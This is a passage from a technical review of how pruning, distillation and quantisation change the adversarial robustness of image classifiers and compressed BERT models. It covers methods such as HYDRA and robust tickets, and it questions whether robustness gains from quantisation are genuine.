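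The advantage was much larger on MNIST, where small networks collapse under PGD training. A network pruned from width 8 to width 1 had 97.31 percent clean accuracy and 92.16 percent under attack, close to the full width-8 network's 93.51 percent under attack. Pruning from width 16 gave only 87.79 percent under attack, so a larger starting network did not always help. Pruning from width 2 failed completely because the width-2 network had failed to train.

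Ye and colleagues attribute the collapse to saddle points, places where the loss is flat although lower losses exist nearby. They suggest that larger networks get past these points more easily. To see whether better starting weights would also work, they tried seven ways of choosing random weights and three optimisers on the width-1 network, running each combination ten times. Nearly all failed. The clear exception was Adam with uniformly distributed starting weights, which averaged 70.47 percent accuracy under attack. Because failed runs score 11.35 percent, most of the ten must have succeeded. The smallest network could therefore learn a robust solution without being pruned from a larger one, although the pruned network was still much more accurate.

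Ye's group also tested the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can train well alone from their original starting weights. On MNIST, a network of width 1 never trained successfully with starting weights inherited from a larger network, and a network of width 2 did so only when the weights came from a network of width 8. Pavlitska and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liao and colleagues that did find robust subnetworks of this kind. Liao's group removed individual weights in repeated rounds and argued that Ye's group had failed because it removed whole filters.

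### Choosing weights by their effect on robustness

Ye and colleagues still decided what to remove by magnitude. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, argued that small weights are not necessarily unimportant for robustness. Their method starts with an adversarially trained network of N weights θ and looks for a mask m of zeros and ones that minimises the loss under attack:

$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta\odot m,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]\quad\text{with at most } k \text{ ones in } m$$

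The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its entry in the mask. Gradient descent cannot directly adjust the mask's zeros and ones, so HYDRA gives every weight a score. To classify an image, the network uses only the k weights with the largest scores in absolute value. The training step then updates all N scores, so a weight that is currently masked out can return. The weights stay fixed until the mask is final, and then HYDRA fine-tunes those that remain.

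With random starting scores, the method did no better at moderate sparsity than training a sparse network from scratch. Sehwag and colleagues instead set each starting score in proportion to the weight's value, so the search begins with magnitude pruning and improves on it.

One test of HYDRA used VGG-16, a convolutional network with 15.3 million weights, with CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra images. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, both in percent, with robust accuracy measured under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts. The dense network had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy.

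| Weights removed | Sparse network trained from scratch | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7 / 45.6 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 80.5 / 49.5 |
| 95% | 71.5 / 42.3 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 78.9 / 48.7 |
| 99% | 34.4 / 24.6 | 63.2 / 34.1 | 73.2 / 41.7 |

At 99 percent sparsity, about 153,000 weights remain. The network pruned with HYDRA was 17.1 points more robust than the sparse network trained from scratch, but 10.2 points less robust than the dense one. It was also 7.6 points more robust than the network pruned by magnitude, so robustness lost by removing the wrong weights can be mistaken for a lack of capacity.

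Gradient masking does not explain these results. An appendix to *HYDRA* reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 48.3 percent for the dense network and 44.8 percent after 95 percent of the weights are removed. This 3.5-point gap is close to the 3.2-point gap under PGD.

How much robust accuracy a network loses to pruning also depends on how the dense network was trained. For a comparison with the method of Ye and colleagues, Sehwag's group pruned a VGG-16 network trained with the original 2017 recipe. Removing 95 percent of the weights with HYDRA raised robust accuracy from 44.2 to 44.7 percent but lowered clean accuracy by 5.4 points. A dense network trained with the newer recipe and extra images was more robust, but lost 3.2 points of robust accuracy at the same sparsity. A likely reason for the difference is that the first network made little use of its extra weights when classifying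 new images.

On ImageNet the losses were much larger. A 50-layer residual network had 32.0 percent robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, and pruning with HYDRA reduced this to 21.4 percent at 95 percent sparsity and 13.0 percent at 99 percent. Clean accuracy fell proportionally almost as much, from 60.2 to 31.5 percent at 99 percent sparsity. The number of weights a network must keep therefore seems to depend on the task.

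Another experiment suggests that choosing which weights to prune is itself a form of training. Sehwag and colleagues started with a conventionally trained VGG-16 that had 95.0 percent clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. They used the adversarial loss to choose half its weights for removal and left the others unchanged. The resulting subnetwork had 43.5 percent robust accuracy, compared with 51.9 percent for a fully adversarially trained network. Weights learned from clean images alone thus contained much of what a robust classifier needed, but the unpruned network's other weights made it fragile.

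### When sparsity helps

Removing some weights can improve an adversarially trained network's robustness. Wang and colleagues removed 70 percent of the weights from a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under PGD barely changed, from 47.1 to 47.3 percent. Sehwag and colleagues found a larger gain on SVHN, where removing 90 percent of the weights raised robust accuracy from 60.1 to 62.8 percent.

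A plausible explanation is that pruning reduces robust overfitting by limiting how closely a network can fit its attacked training images. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) supports this, finding that the right amount of sparsity during adversarial training substantially narrows the gap between training and test robustness.

Too much sparsity usually harms robustness before it harms clean accuracy. Sehwag's group measured this in a small VGG network with 460,000 weights, made sparse before training. With 75 percent of the weights missing, the network kept 92 percent of the dense network's clean accuracy after ordinary training, but 74 percent of its robust accuracy after adversarial training. The drop was smaller in larger networks, though robustness still fell faster than clean accuracy. Someone who prunes until clean accuracy starts to fall may therefore have lost robustness already.

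### Removing weights, filters or bits

Removing whole filters does more damage than removing scattered weights. When Wang and colleagues removed 65 percent of the filters from their PGD-trained MNIST network, its accuracy under PGD fell from 92.5 to 75.4 percent. Removing 94 percent of the individual weights instead lowered it by less than 2 points. Ye and colleagues also found that filter pruning was the worst of three methods on CIFAR-10.

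In VGG-16, removing half the filters by magnitude cut robust accuracy from about 51 to 34.7 percent, and choosing the filters with HYDRA instead raised the result only to 38.0 percent. Halving the filters removes roughly three quarters of the weights, yet it reduced robustness far more than removing 90 percent of the weights individually. The superposition account of Stevinson and colleagues predicts this, since filter pruning removes dimensions in which the network stores features. But filter pruning also gives the algorithm far fewer choices about what to keep, which could explain the result too.

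*Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ATMC, a method that combines pruning, quantisation and factorisation (replacing a large matrix with a product of simpler ones). ATMC writes each weight matrix as W = UV + C, where U, V and C have few non-zero entries, and limits how many different values those entries can take. It minimises the adversarial loss subject to these limits.

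Optimising for size and robustness together worked better than doing one after the other. Using a version of their method without factorisation or quantisation, Gui and colleagues kept 0.5 percent of the weights of a 34-layer residual network. The pruned network had 48.1 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 45.7 percent for magnitude pruning followed by adversarial fine-tuning.

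Gui and colleagues also report that ordinary pruning preserves clean accuracy but reduces robustness. However, their ordinary pruned network was never adversarially trained, and the networks they compared it with were, so its low robustness may have nothing to do with pruning.

Reducing precision lowered accuracy less than removing more weights did. When Sehwag's group stored its pruned networks with 8 bits per weight, both clean and robust accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, even at 99 percent sparsity.

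### Retraining after compression

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that retraining is crucial to how robust a pruned network appears, and that most networks are more robust with it. They note that both of the early favourable studies retrained their networks. But retraining does not explain the contradictory results of 2018, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks. Retraining matters more for adversarially trained networks, where the kind of retraining is decisive.

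*An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues, 2024) examines filter pruning of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Without retraining, the pruned network had 35.3 percent robust accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean images raised clean accuracy from 75.0 to 89.3 percent but reduced robust accuracy to 3.3 percent. Fine-tuning on adversarial images instead raised robust accuracy to 57.1 percent, about the same as before pruning.

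They next trained ResNet-18 on clean images, pruned it, and only then fine-tuned it on adversarial images, for three passes through the data. Its robust accuracy rose from zero to about 57 percent, compared with 57 to 58 percent for an unpruned network with full adversarial training. A similar network quantised to 8 bits reached 60.0 percent. Full adversarial training took about 118 minutes, while fine-tuning a compressed network took about 10.

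If this result holds more widely, the large network is not needed during adversarial training. It could learn useful features from clean images, and adversarial training of a smaller network could then make those features robust. But Thorsteinsson and colleagues did not train a small network from scratch in the same two stages, so they cannot tell whether the large one contributed anything.

Thorsteinsson and colleagues' baselines were also weak. They trained for only 20 passes through the training data, and in their larger experiments a fully adversarially trained wide residual network kept only 16 to 20 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Gowal and colleagues had reached more than 50 percent with networks of this general type. Matching an undertrained network is much easier than matching a good one. Thorsteinsson and colleagues acknowledge that their adversarial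 training was inadequate on the two hardest datasets.

### Finding a robust network and storing one

Pavlitska and colleagues also point out that the apparent effect of pruning depends on the comparison. A pruned network is usually no more robust than the larger network it came from, but it is usually more robust than a network of its own size trained from scratch.

Together, the two comparisons roughly measure how much robustness depends on network size during training and how much on the size kept after pruning. The total benefit of size is the difference in robust accuracy between the large network and the small one trained alone. The part of this difference that the pruned network recovers required extra capacity only during training. The table applies this measure to robust accuracies, in percent, from Ye and colleagues and Sehwag and colleagues.

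| Network and reduction | Large | Pruned | Small, trained alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 8 to 1 (Ye) | 93.5 | 92.2 | 11.4 | 98 |
| VGG-16, 90% of weights removed (Sehwag) | 51.9 | 49.5 | 45.6 | 62 |
| VGG-16, 99% of weights removed (Sehwag) | 51.9 | 41.7 | 24.6 | 63 |
| ResNet-18, width 16 to 1 (Ye) | 49.3 | 38.0 | 34.4 | 24 |

On MNIST, nearly all the benefit of a larger network came from having the extra capacity during training. That share was a little under two thirds when HYDRA removed individual weights on CIFAR-10, and only about a quarter when Ye and colleagues removed filters.

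This measure depends on both the pruning method and how small networks are trained. A better pruning method would recover more, as HYDRA did compared with magnitude pruning, which recovered only 35 percent at 99 percent sparsity. The loss that remains after pruning therefore does not prove that a small network cannot store a more robust solution. Better training of small networks would reduce the share that depends on starting large. Ye and colleagues did this on MNIST with uniform starting weights, as did Liu and colleagues by gradually increasing ε.

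The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one from 2017. With standard adversarial training, a network may need more capacity to learn a robust solution than to store it. But the losses on ImageNet and after heavy filter pruning suggest that the capacity left after pruning also matters, especially on harder tasks.

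## Compressed BERT models under attack, 2021 and 2022

The pruning experiments on images used networks trained from scratch for one task, often with adversarial training. BERT acquires most of its abilities during pre-training. A compressed BERT may therefore be small during fine-tuning and use, but still take its weights from a model that was large during pre-training, or learn from that model's outputs.

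The attacks also differ, since they replace whole words. The 2017 claim was about the capacity that adversarial training needs, but most developers fine-tune language models on clean text only. Experiments on these ordinary BERT models test whether removing parameters makes an undefended model easier to fool. Undefended models have little robustness to begin with, so any effect of size is hard to measure.

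### Ten versions of BERT

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, compressed BERT in nine ways and attacked each version with TextFooler. They tested the models on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Model | Layers | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | Average queries |
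|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 12 | 84.5 | 8.1 | 89.6 |
| Truncated, then fine-tuned | 6 | 81.1 | 4.4 | 78.0 |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 82.4 | 5.9 | 80.8 |
| Distilled on outputs alone | 6 | 81.1 | 6.2 | 80.1 |
| BERT-PKD | 6 | 81.3 | 6.4 | 81.9 |
| TinyBERT | 6 | 82.7 | 6.7 | 82.1 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | 6 | 81.8 | 8.3 | 89.7 |
| 45% of attention heads pruned | 12 | 80.9 | 9.1 | 90.5 |
| 8-bit, quantised during training | 12 | 83.4 | 6.8 | 82.7 |
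| 8-bit, quantised after training | 12 | 80.7 | 40.2 | 91.6 |

The truncated model, which keeps half of BERT's layers, has about half of BERT's accuracy under attack. The other five six-layer models all did better, so size alone does not explain the drop. BERT-of-Theseus, whose training gradually replaces the original layers with fewer substitutes, matched the full model. DistilBERT and TinyBERT learn from a larger model during pre-training, while BERT-PKD does so during training on the task itself. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between the two approaches.

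Pruning attention heads, the parallel units each layer uses to combine information from different words, slightly raised accuracy under attack. The gain disappeared when Xu's group fine-tuned the pruned model again, which left accuracy under attack at 7.2 percent.

These differences are all small in practice. Apart from the model quantised after training, TextFooler fooled every version on roughly 89 to 95 percent of the inputs it had classified correctly. The experiment shows that how a six-layer model is trained can matter as much as the missing layers, but all the models compared were nearly defenceless.

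### Quantisation: robustness or a failed attack

The only large effect, an increase from 8.1 to 40.2 percent, came from rounding the weights of a finished model to 8 bits. That model still has all its layers and parameters, so a loss of either cannot explain the increase. Low precision cannot fully explain it either, because the model that Xu's group trained to work at 8 bits scored 6.8 percent. Fine-tuning the rounded model again lowered its score to 7.1 percent.

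The gain appeared whenever rounding was the last step. Rounding raised the score of a distilled version of the head-pruned model from 8.3 to 38.4 percent and that of a distilled BERT-of-Theseus from 8.0 to 36.5 percent. A rounded six-layer model scored far higher than the full-precision twelve-layer BERT.

Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as regularisation, which limits overfitting, and that further fine-tuning makes the model overfit again. They did not test this explanation. Regularisation that reduces overfitting should also improve accuracy on new clean inputs, but clean accuracy fell by 3.8 points after rounding and partly recovered with fine-tuning.

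Another possibility is that rounding disrupts the attack. TextFooler uses no gradients, but it relies on small changes in the model's confidence to rank words and choose synonyms. Suppose deleting one word lowers the confidence by 0.03 and deleting another lowers it by 0.01. If rounding shifts each confidence score by up to 0.05 in either direction, the ranking of the two words is close to random. The search can then miss adversarial examples that exist, much as a gradient attack does under gradient masking.

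The query counts give some reason to be suspicious of the gain from rounding. TextFooler works through its whole list of words when an attack fails, so it should need more queries against a model that resists it. On SST-2, a dataset of short extracts from film reviews, rounding raised accuracy under attack from 7.5 to 26.5 percent but raised the average number of queries by only 6 percent. The robust subnetwork that Zheng and colleagues found for the same dataset had a similar gain in accuracy, from 5.0 to 26.7 percent, and the attack needed 52 percent more queries. Xu and colleagues do not explain why their query count rose so little.

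A later study, with a weaker test, also seems to show that quantisation helps. In *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024) quantised BERT and DistilBERT to 8 bits and used three word-substitution attacks on two datasets. Accuracy under attack rose by 18.7 points on average. For BERT on SST-2, it rose from 6.0 to 27.0 percent under TextFooler and from 12.0 to 55.7 percent under PWWS, another greedy attack.

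Neshaei and colleagues say they generated the adversarial examples first and then gave them to both the original and the quantised models. If they built the examples on the original model, they tested the quantised one only against a transfer attack. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so its examples tend to lie just past the decision boundary of the model it attacked. If an altered review leaves the original model 51 percent confident in the wrong label, a rounding error that lowers that confidence by two points can restore the right one. The quantised model could therefore do much better on these texts and still be just as easy to attack directly.

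The same doubt applies to their comparison with adversarial training. On a dataset of tweets labelled by emotion, BERT scored 2.0 percent under TextFooler, compared with 5.3 percent after training on adversarial examples and 19.9 percent after quantisation. The comparison would unfairly favour quantisation if the attack targeted the adversarially trained model directly but not the quantised one.

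Work on images shows how to settle such questions. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied CIFAR-10 classifiers with one-bit weights. Under PGD at ε = 8, an 18-layer residual network had zero accuracy at full precision and 27.0 percent with one-bit weights. Restarting the attack 20 times reduced the one-bit network's accuracy to 17.9 percent. Extra PGD steps did not help, but adversarial examples built on the full-precision network fooled the one-bit network more often than direct attacks did, which is a sign of gradient masking. Gupta and Ajanthan then multiplied the one-bit network's class scores by a suitable constant. This restored useful gradients without changing any of the network's decisions, and PGD then succeeded almost every time.

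A comparable test for text would let the attacker search on the full-precision BERT and check each candidate on the quantised model until it made a mistake. The attacker could also try several random word orders and keep more than one candidate at a time. If accuracy stayed near 40 percent, the case for real robustness would be much stronger. If it fell back towards 8 percent, the original figure would mostly reflect the attack's failure to find adversarial examples that existed.

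Formal proofs of robustness do not depend on a particular attack. In *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020) measured how well quantised networks preserve proven guarantees, using programs that check logical formulas. They found the quantised networks 98.6 to 99.7 percent as robust as the full-precision ones. This result may not carry over to BERT, but it gives no reason to expect a fivefold gain from rounding.

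### Shortcuts and models of equal size

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) studied another weakness, reliance on shortcuts. In MNLI, the first sentence often implies the second when the second repeats its words, so a model can score well by counting shared words. HANS, a test set of 30,000 synthetic sentence pairs, breaks this pattern. "The judge thanked the pilot" and "the pilot thanked the judge" share every word, but the first does not imply the second. These test sets are fixed, and no attacker searches for each model's errors, so a model could do well on them and still fail under TextFooler.

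To compare models, Du's group first calculates the share of its ordinary accuracy that a model loses on the harder test set:

$$\Delta = \frac{F_{\text{ordinary}}-F_{\text{hard}}}{F_{\text{ordinary}}},\qquad \text{relative bias}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{compressed}}}{\Delta_{\text{BERT}}}$$

Full BERT scores 84.2 percent on MNLI and 59.8 on HANS, so Δ = 24.4/84.2 = 0.290. With 20 percent of its weights pruned by magnitude, it scores 84.4 and 55.5, so Δ = 28.9/84.4 = 0.342. The relative bias is 0.342/0.290, or 1.18. The pruned model is slightly more accurate on MNLI, so a developer who tested only on MNLI would miss the drop on HANS.

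Relative bias has a narrow range here, because guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on HANS. A model with BERT's ordinary accuracy that guessed on HANS would have a relative bias of 1.40. Relative bias can also improve when a model gets worse. Between 60 and 70 percent sparsity, accuracy fell on both MNLI and HANS, but relative bias improved from 1.27 to 1.25 because the drop on MNLI was larger.

Du and colleagues also compared several models with about 66 million parameters. The last column averages relative bias over three tasks: MNLI, checking claims against evidence, and recognising duplicate questions.

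| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Average relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with 40% of weights pruned | 65.4 | 84.0 | 54.7 | 1.101 |
| Six layers, pre-trained from scratch | 66 | 81.6 | 52.2 | 1.130 |
| Six layers, truncated | 66 | 80.8 | 51.6 | 1.155 |
| DistilBERT | 66 | 82.3 | 51.2 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM, another distilled model | 66 | 83.1 | 51.4 | 1.162 |

Size alone cannot explain these differences. A BERT with 70 percent of its weights pruned had fewer parameters than the six-layer models, but its average bias of 1.127 was lower than any of theirs. The pruned models keep all twelve layers and their full width, so depth may matter more here than the number of weights.

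The sizes may match less closely than they appear to in the table. Du's group pruned only the layers above the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. If the 40 percent refers to those layers alone, about 75 million parameters remain.

Du and colleagues note that the six-layer model pre-trained from scratch, without compression, did better than the distilled models on two of the three tasks. They also removed 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads from each of three models. These models were the same size, but their HANS scores ranged from 53.7 to 55.5 percent. Du and colleagues conclude that low capacity explains only part of the problem and that compression itself plays a significant role.

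Their figures can also be read as giving capacity a larger role. The uncompressed six-layer model has a bias of 1.130 and the distilled ones about 1.160, so roughly four fifths of the distilled models' extra bias appears without distillation. The remaining difference is about one point on HANS, where results vary a lot between training runs. In later experiments with BERT-large, a bigger version of the model, repeated runs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

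Changing the training can recover much of the robustness lost to compression without making the model larger. Du and colleagues found that as sparsity rises, pruned models lose more accuracy on hard examples than on those that shortcuts can solve. To identify the easy examples, they pruned BERT to five levels of sparsity and measured how much the loss on each training example varied between them. They treated examples with little variation as easy, and trained the compressed model on a less confident version of the full model's predictions for them. On the easiest MNLI examples, probabilities of 90, 7 and 3 percent would become about 68, 19 and 12 percent.

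For the model with 40 percent of its weights pruned, this method raised HANS accuracy from 54.7 to 58.6 percent and reduced average relative bias from 1.10 to 0.99. For MiniLM, it raised HANS accuracy from 51.4 to 57.8 percent. The comparison with full BERT is not quite fair, because Du's group did not train the full model with this method.

### Subnetworks that rely less on shortcuts

Du and colleagues found that pruning makes BERT rely more on shortcuts, while *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) reports subnetworks that rely on them less. Liu's group used magnitude pruning and a method that learns which weights to keep without changing their values, and combined both with a training loss designed to discourage shortcuts.

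The loss uses a second, very simple model whose only inputs are features such as word overlap. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose there are two labels, and the simple model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 while BERT gives it 0.5. The combined probability is 0.9, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11 and the example has little influence on BERT. Examples whose labels can't be predicted from word overlap keep more of their influence.

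With this loss, the subnetworks kept at least 95 percent of full BERT's ordinary accuracy even with up to 70 percent of the weights removed, and they outperformed an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT on the harder test sets. The learned masks removed some weights without changing the others, so the fine-tuned BERT already contained a solution less dependent on shortcuts. When Liu's group also used training examples from HANS to choose the masks, the subnetworks scored close to 100 percent on HANS. This result shows what the weights can represent, but such examples would not be available for an unknown shortcut.

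The benefit comes mainly from the loss. On HANS, the ordinary full BERT-large model scored 69.4 percent, a subnetwork with half the weights and the new loss scored 75.4, and a full model trained with the new loss scored 76.3. Removing half the weights therefore lowered the score by about one point when both models had the same kind of loss. For BERT-base, too, subnetworks could match a full model trained with this loss but not beat it.

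Results for pruning with the ordinary loss still conflict. Liu and colleagues report a small improvement on HANS, whereas Du and colleagues report a drop of several points. Training time may explain some of the difference. Du and colleagues trained every model for five passes through the data and warn that longer training can improve results on these harder test sets. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the full BERT on MNLI for three passes, then trained for another five during pruning, so their pruned models had more training than the full one.

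At high sparsity, how weights are removed can matter more than how many remain. When Liu's group learned a mask for BERT-large at a fixed 70 percent sparsity, some runs failed and the average HANS score was 60.2 percent. Increasing sparsity gradually from 50 to 70 percent raised the average to 70.2 percent. The group attributes the failures to an abrupt loss of capacity that makes optimisation difficult.

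Robustness also does not follow parameter count in some multilingual models. Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, fine-tuned a multilingual BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in 40 languages. They tested it on sentences after randomly swapping each name for another of the same type. The full model failed almost completely, while models with at least half the weights in their main layers pruned came close to their normal performance.

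When Ogueji and colleagues pruned the word embeddings as well, the models failed on swapped names just as the full model had. The abrupt change at moderate sparsity suggests that fine-tuning had made the full model memorise names, and that pruning the main layers interfered with this. Random swaps are a milder test than an attack because the names are not chosen to cause errors.

### Finding robust tickets

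Zheng and colleagues reintroduced adversarial attacks into the search for a subnetwork. They looked for a robust ticket, a subnetwork of BERT that, once fine-tuned, resists attacks better than the full model. Their method starts with a fine-tuned BERT and learns a mask m while keeping the weights θ fixed.

HYDRA, the pruning method for image classifiers, chose its masks through adjustable scores. Zheng's group instead gives each weight a random gate that usually ends up at zero or one:

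$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha\right]\right),\qquad m=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,1.2s-0.1)\big)$$

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ maps its input to the same range, β controls how sharply the gate switches, and training adjusts α. Stretching and clipping s produces exact zeros and ones. For example, s = 0.05 stretches to −0.04, which is clipped to 0, and s = 0.95 stretches to 1.04, which is clipped to 1.

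The search then minimises the loss under attack plus a penalty on the number of open gates:

$$\min_m\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta;\,m\odot\theta),\,y\big)\right]+\lambda R(m)$$

The perturbation δ changes the numerical representation of the text, and R is the average probability that a gate is open. After 20 passes through the data, Zheng's group removes the weights with the lowest α, resets the others to their pre-trained values and fine-tunes them with BERT's default settings. HYDRA, by contrast, usually started with an adversarially trained network.

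The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under TextFooler, both in percent. All three subnetworks have a sparsity of 20 percent for IMDB, 40 percent for AG News (news articles sorted by topic) and 30 percent for SST-2. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training for the full model.

| Model | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 94.1 / 12.2 | 94.7 / 14.9 | 92.0 / 5.0 |
| Full BERT with FreeLB | 94.8 / 27.2 | 95.2 / 24.3 | 91.6 / 14.4 |
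| Subnetwork chosen by magnitude | 94.0 / 7.2 | 93.7 / 11.0 | 92.1 / 4.1 |
| Random subnetwork | 93.1 / 7.4 | 94.0 / 6.3 | 83.2 / 2.4 |
| Robust ticket | 93.8 / 55.6 | 94.9 / 28.5 | 90.9 / 26.7 |

On IMDB, three subnetworks with the same number of weights had accuracies under attack of 7.2, 7.4 and 55.6 percent. The difference came almost entirely from which weights were kept, and clean accuracy barely reflected it. The robust ticket also needed the adversarial loss. Accuracy under attack was 5.4 percent when the mask was learned without that loss, and 15.1 percent when magnitude pruning replaced the learned mask.

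IMDB was the most favourable case. On MNLI, a robust ticket raised accuracy under TextFooler attack from 7.7 to 18.4 percent. Zheng's group also chose the sparsity that gave the best robustness and used it for the other subnetworks, which favours the robust ticket.

This result is less likely than the quantisation gain to come from a failed search for adversarial examples. On IMDB, TextFooler's average query count rose from 1,210 to 1,988, and two other attacks, one of which also introduces misspellings, left the ticket with 55 to 58 percent accuracy. But none of these attacks was adapted to the ticket, so its true robustness may be lower.

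As sparsity increased, the tickets' robustness first rose and then fell, eventually to the level of ordinary subnetworks. It fell faster than clean accuracy, as it does in pruned image classifiers. Some parameters are therefore unnecessary for robustness or harmful to it, but a robust ticket cannot be arbitrarily small.

Two further experiments separate the effect of the number of weights from the effect of their pre-trained values. Zheng's group first kept the ticket's structure but started its weights at random values. Accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler fell to 0.2 percent, although clean accuracy was still 87.9 percent. They then restored the full network, keeping the ticket's pre-trained weights and starting all the others at random. Its accuracy under attack was 13.4 percent on IMDB, barely above ordinary BERT's, and 15.7 percent on SST-2, three times ordinary BERT's.

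The same full-size model reached 27.5 percent on SST-2, matching the ticket, when it was fine-tuned for ten passes instead of three. Some of that gain may come from the longer training, and Zheng and colleagues report no ordinary BERT trained for ten passes for comparison. But replacing some of BERT's pre-trained weights with random ones, without removing any parameters, had already made it more robust after three passes.

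## The claim that pre-trained knowledge matters more than size, 2023

Zheng and colleagues had found BERT subnetworks of equal size whose accuracy under attack ranged from 7 to 56 percent, so the number of weights could not explain the difference. Li, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Pruning*, proposed that a pruned language model is robust in proportion to the pre-trained knowledge it keeps. They designed a pruning method to keep as much of that knowledge as possible, and their pruned models resisted TextFooler far better than other pruned versions of BERT. Some were also more robust than the unpruned model they came from, which the proposal does not easily explain.

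A word-substitution attack replaces words in a sentence with similar ones. In a pair of sentences from SST-2, for example, one version calls the director Nolan an "inventive filmmaker" and the other a "shrewd scriptwriter". During pre-training, BERT learns that such words appear in similar contexts, so a model that retains this knowledge should represent both sentences similarly. Li and colleagues argue that a model without it treats the substitute as an unrelated vocabulary entry. The model then depends on particular words that it came to associate with a label during fine-tuning, and the attack replaces those words.

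This cannot be literally true of their own pruned models, because the method removes weights only from the layers above the word embeddings. Any similarity between two words in the embeddings is still present at the input. If a pruned model treats synonyms as unrelated, the later layers must be losing that similarity.

### A robust model to start from

If a pruned model fails under attack, the cause may be the pruning or a weakness in the model before pruning. To make the cause clearer, Li's group first built a more robust full-size BERT. They fine-tuned candidate models with ten recipes that differed in learning rate, optimiser and length of training, from 3 to 30 passes through the data. Five of the recipes appear to include adversarial training.

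They then ranked the candidates by accuracy under attack. Starting with the best one, they tried adding each of the others to an average of the weights and kept it only if the result was at least as good. On SST-2, the averaged model had 30.4 percent accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 12.7 percent for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT and 28.3 percent for one trained with FreeLB. Averaging adds no parameters, so the gain of almost 18 points over ordinary fine-tuning does not come from a larger model.

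### Removing one weight

The pruning step comes from *Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, Singh and Alistarh, 2022), which adapted Optimal Brain Surgeon, a technique from the early 1990s. The step prunes each layer separately. If W is the layer's weights and X is its inputs for a small set of calibration sentences, the aim is to find sparse weights Ŵ that minimise the squared difference between the outputs WX and ŴX.

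Each row of W produces one output, so the method can handle the rows separately. For a row w, the matrix H = 2XXᵀ, called the Hessian, gives the rate at which the error grows as the weights move away from their original values. The method removes the weight with the lowest score and then adjusts the others:

$$p=\arg\min_p \frac{w_p^2}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}},\qquad w \leftarrow w-\frac{w_p}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}}\,H^{-1}_{:,p}$$

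A large entry [H⁻¹]ₚₚ means the remaining weights can largely make up for the loss of weight p, so removing it does little damage.

Take a row with two weights, (1, 2), and two calibration inputs, (3, 1) and (1, 1). The original outputs are 5 and 3, and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}20&8\\8&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.5\\-0.5&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

- The scores are 1²/0.25 = 4 for the first weight and 2²/1.25 = 3.2 for the second, so the method removes the second weight even though it is larger.
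- The adjustment raises the first weight from 1 to 1.8. The outputs become 5.4 and 1.8, and the squared errors add up to 1.6.
- Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight and leave the second at 2. Both outputs would then be 2, with a total squared error of 10.

The formula gives the best single weight to remove exactly, because the error is a quadratic function of the weights. Removing the best weight at each step may still miss the best overall set, which would take too much computation to find for a real layer. Even this step-by-step method was once impractical for large networks. Frantar and colleagues made it feasible by updating the inverse Hessian after each removal instead of recomputing it, and could prune a 50-layer residual network in a little over an hour on one GPU.

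### Correcting for the layers already pruned

Once the first layer has lost some weights, its outputs change slightly, and the second layer receives inputs for which its weights were not trained. Frantar's version prunes every layer independently, using the inputs it would have received in the original model. Li and colleagues instead work from the first layer to the last. At each layer they recompute the Hessian from the altered inputs X̂ and solve for new weights that bring the output as close as possible to the original output Y. With one example per row of X̂ and Y, the solution is

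$$\bar W=(\hat X^{\top}\hat X)^{-1}\hat X^{\top}Y$$

For example, suppose a layer with a single weight of 2 used to receive an input of 1.0, and pruning the earlier layers has lowered that input to 0.8. The layer would now output 1.6 instead of 2.0, so the method changes the weight to 2.5 to restore the output. It makes this correction before choosing what to remove. It also refits the layers it does not prune, including the final classifier.

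The procedure needs 256 to 1,024 calibration sentences and no retraining. Using more sentences improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, up to a point. The required computation grows with the cube of the number of inputs to a layer, and the group warns that the method may not be feasible for models with billions of parameters.

### Results on BERT

The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under TextFooler, both in percent. Parameter counts leave out the word embeddings.

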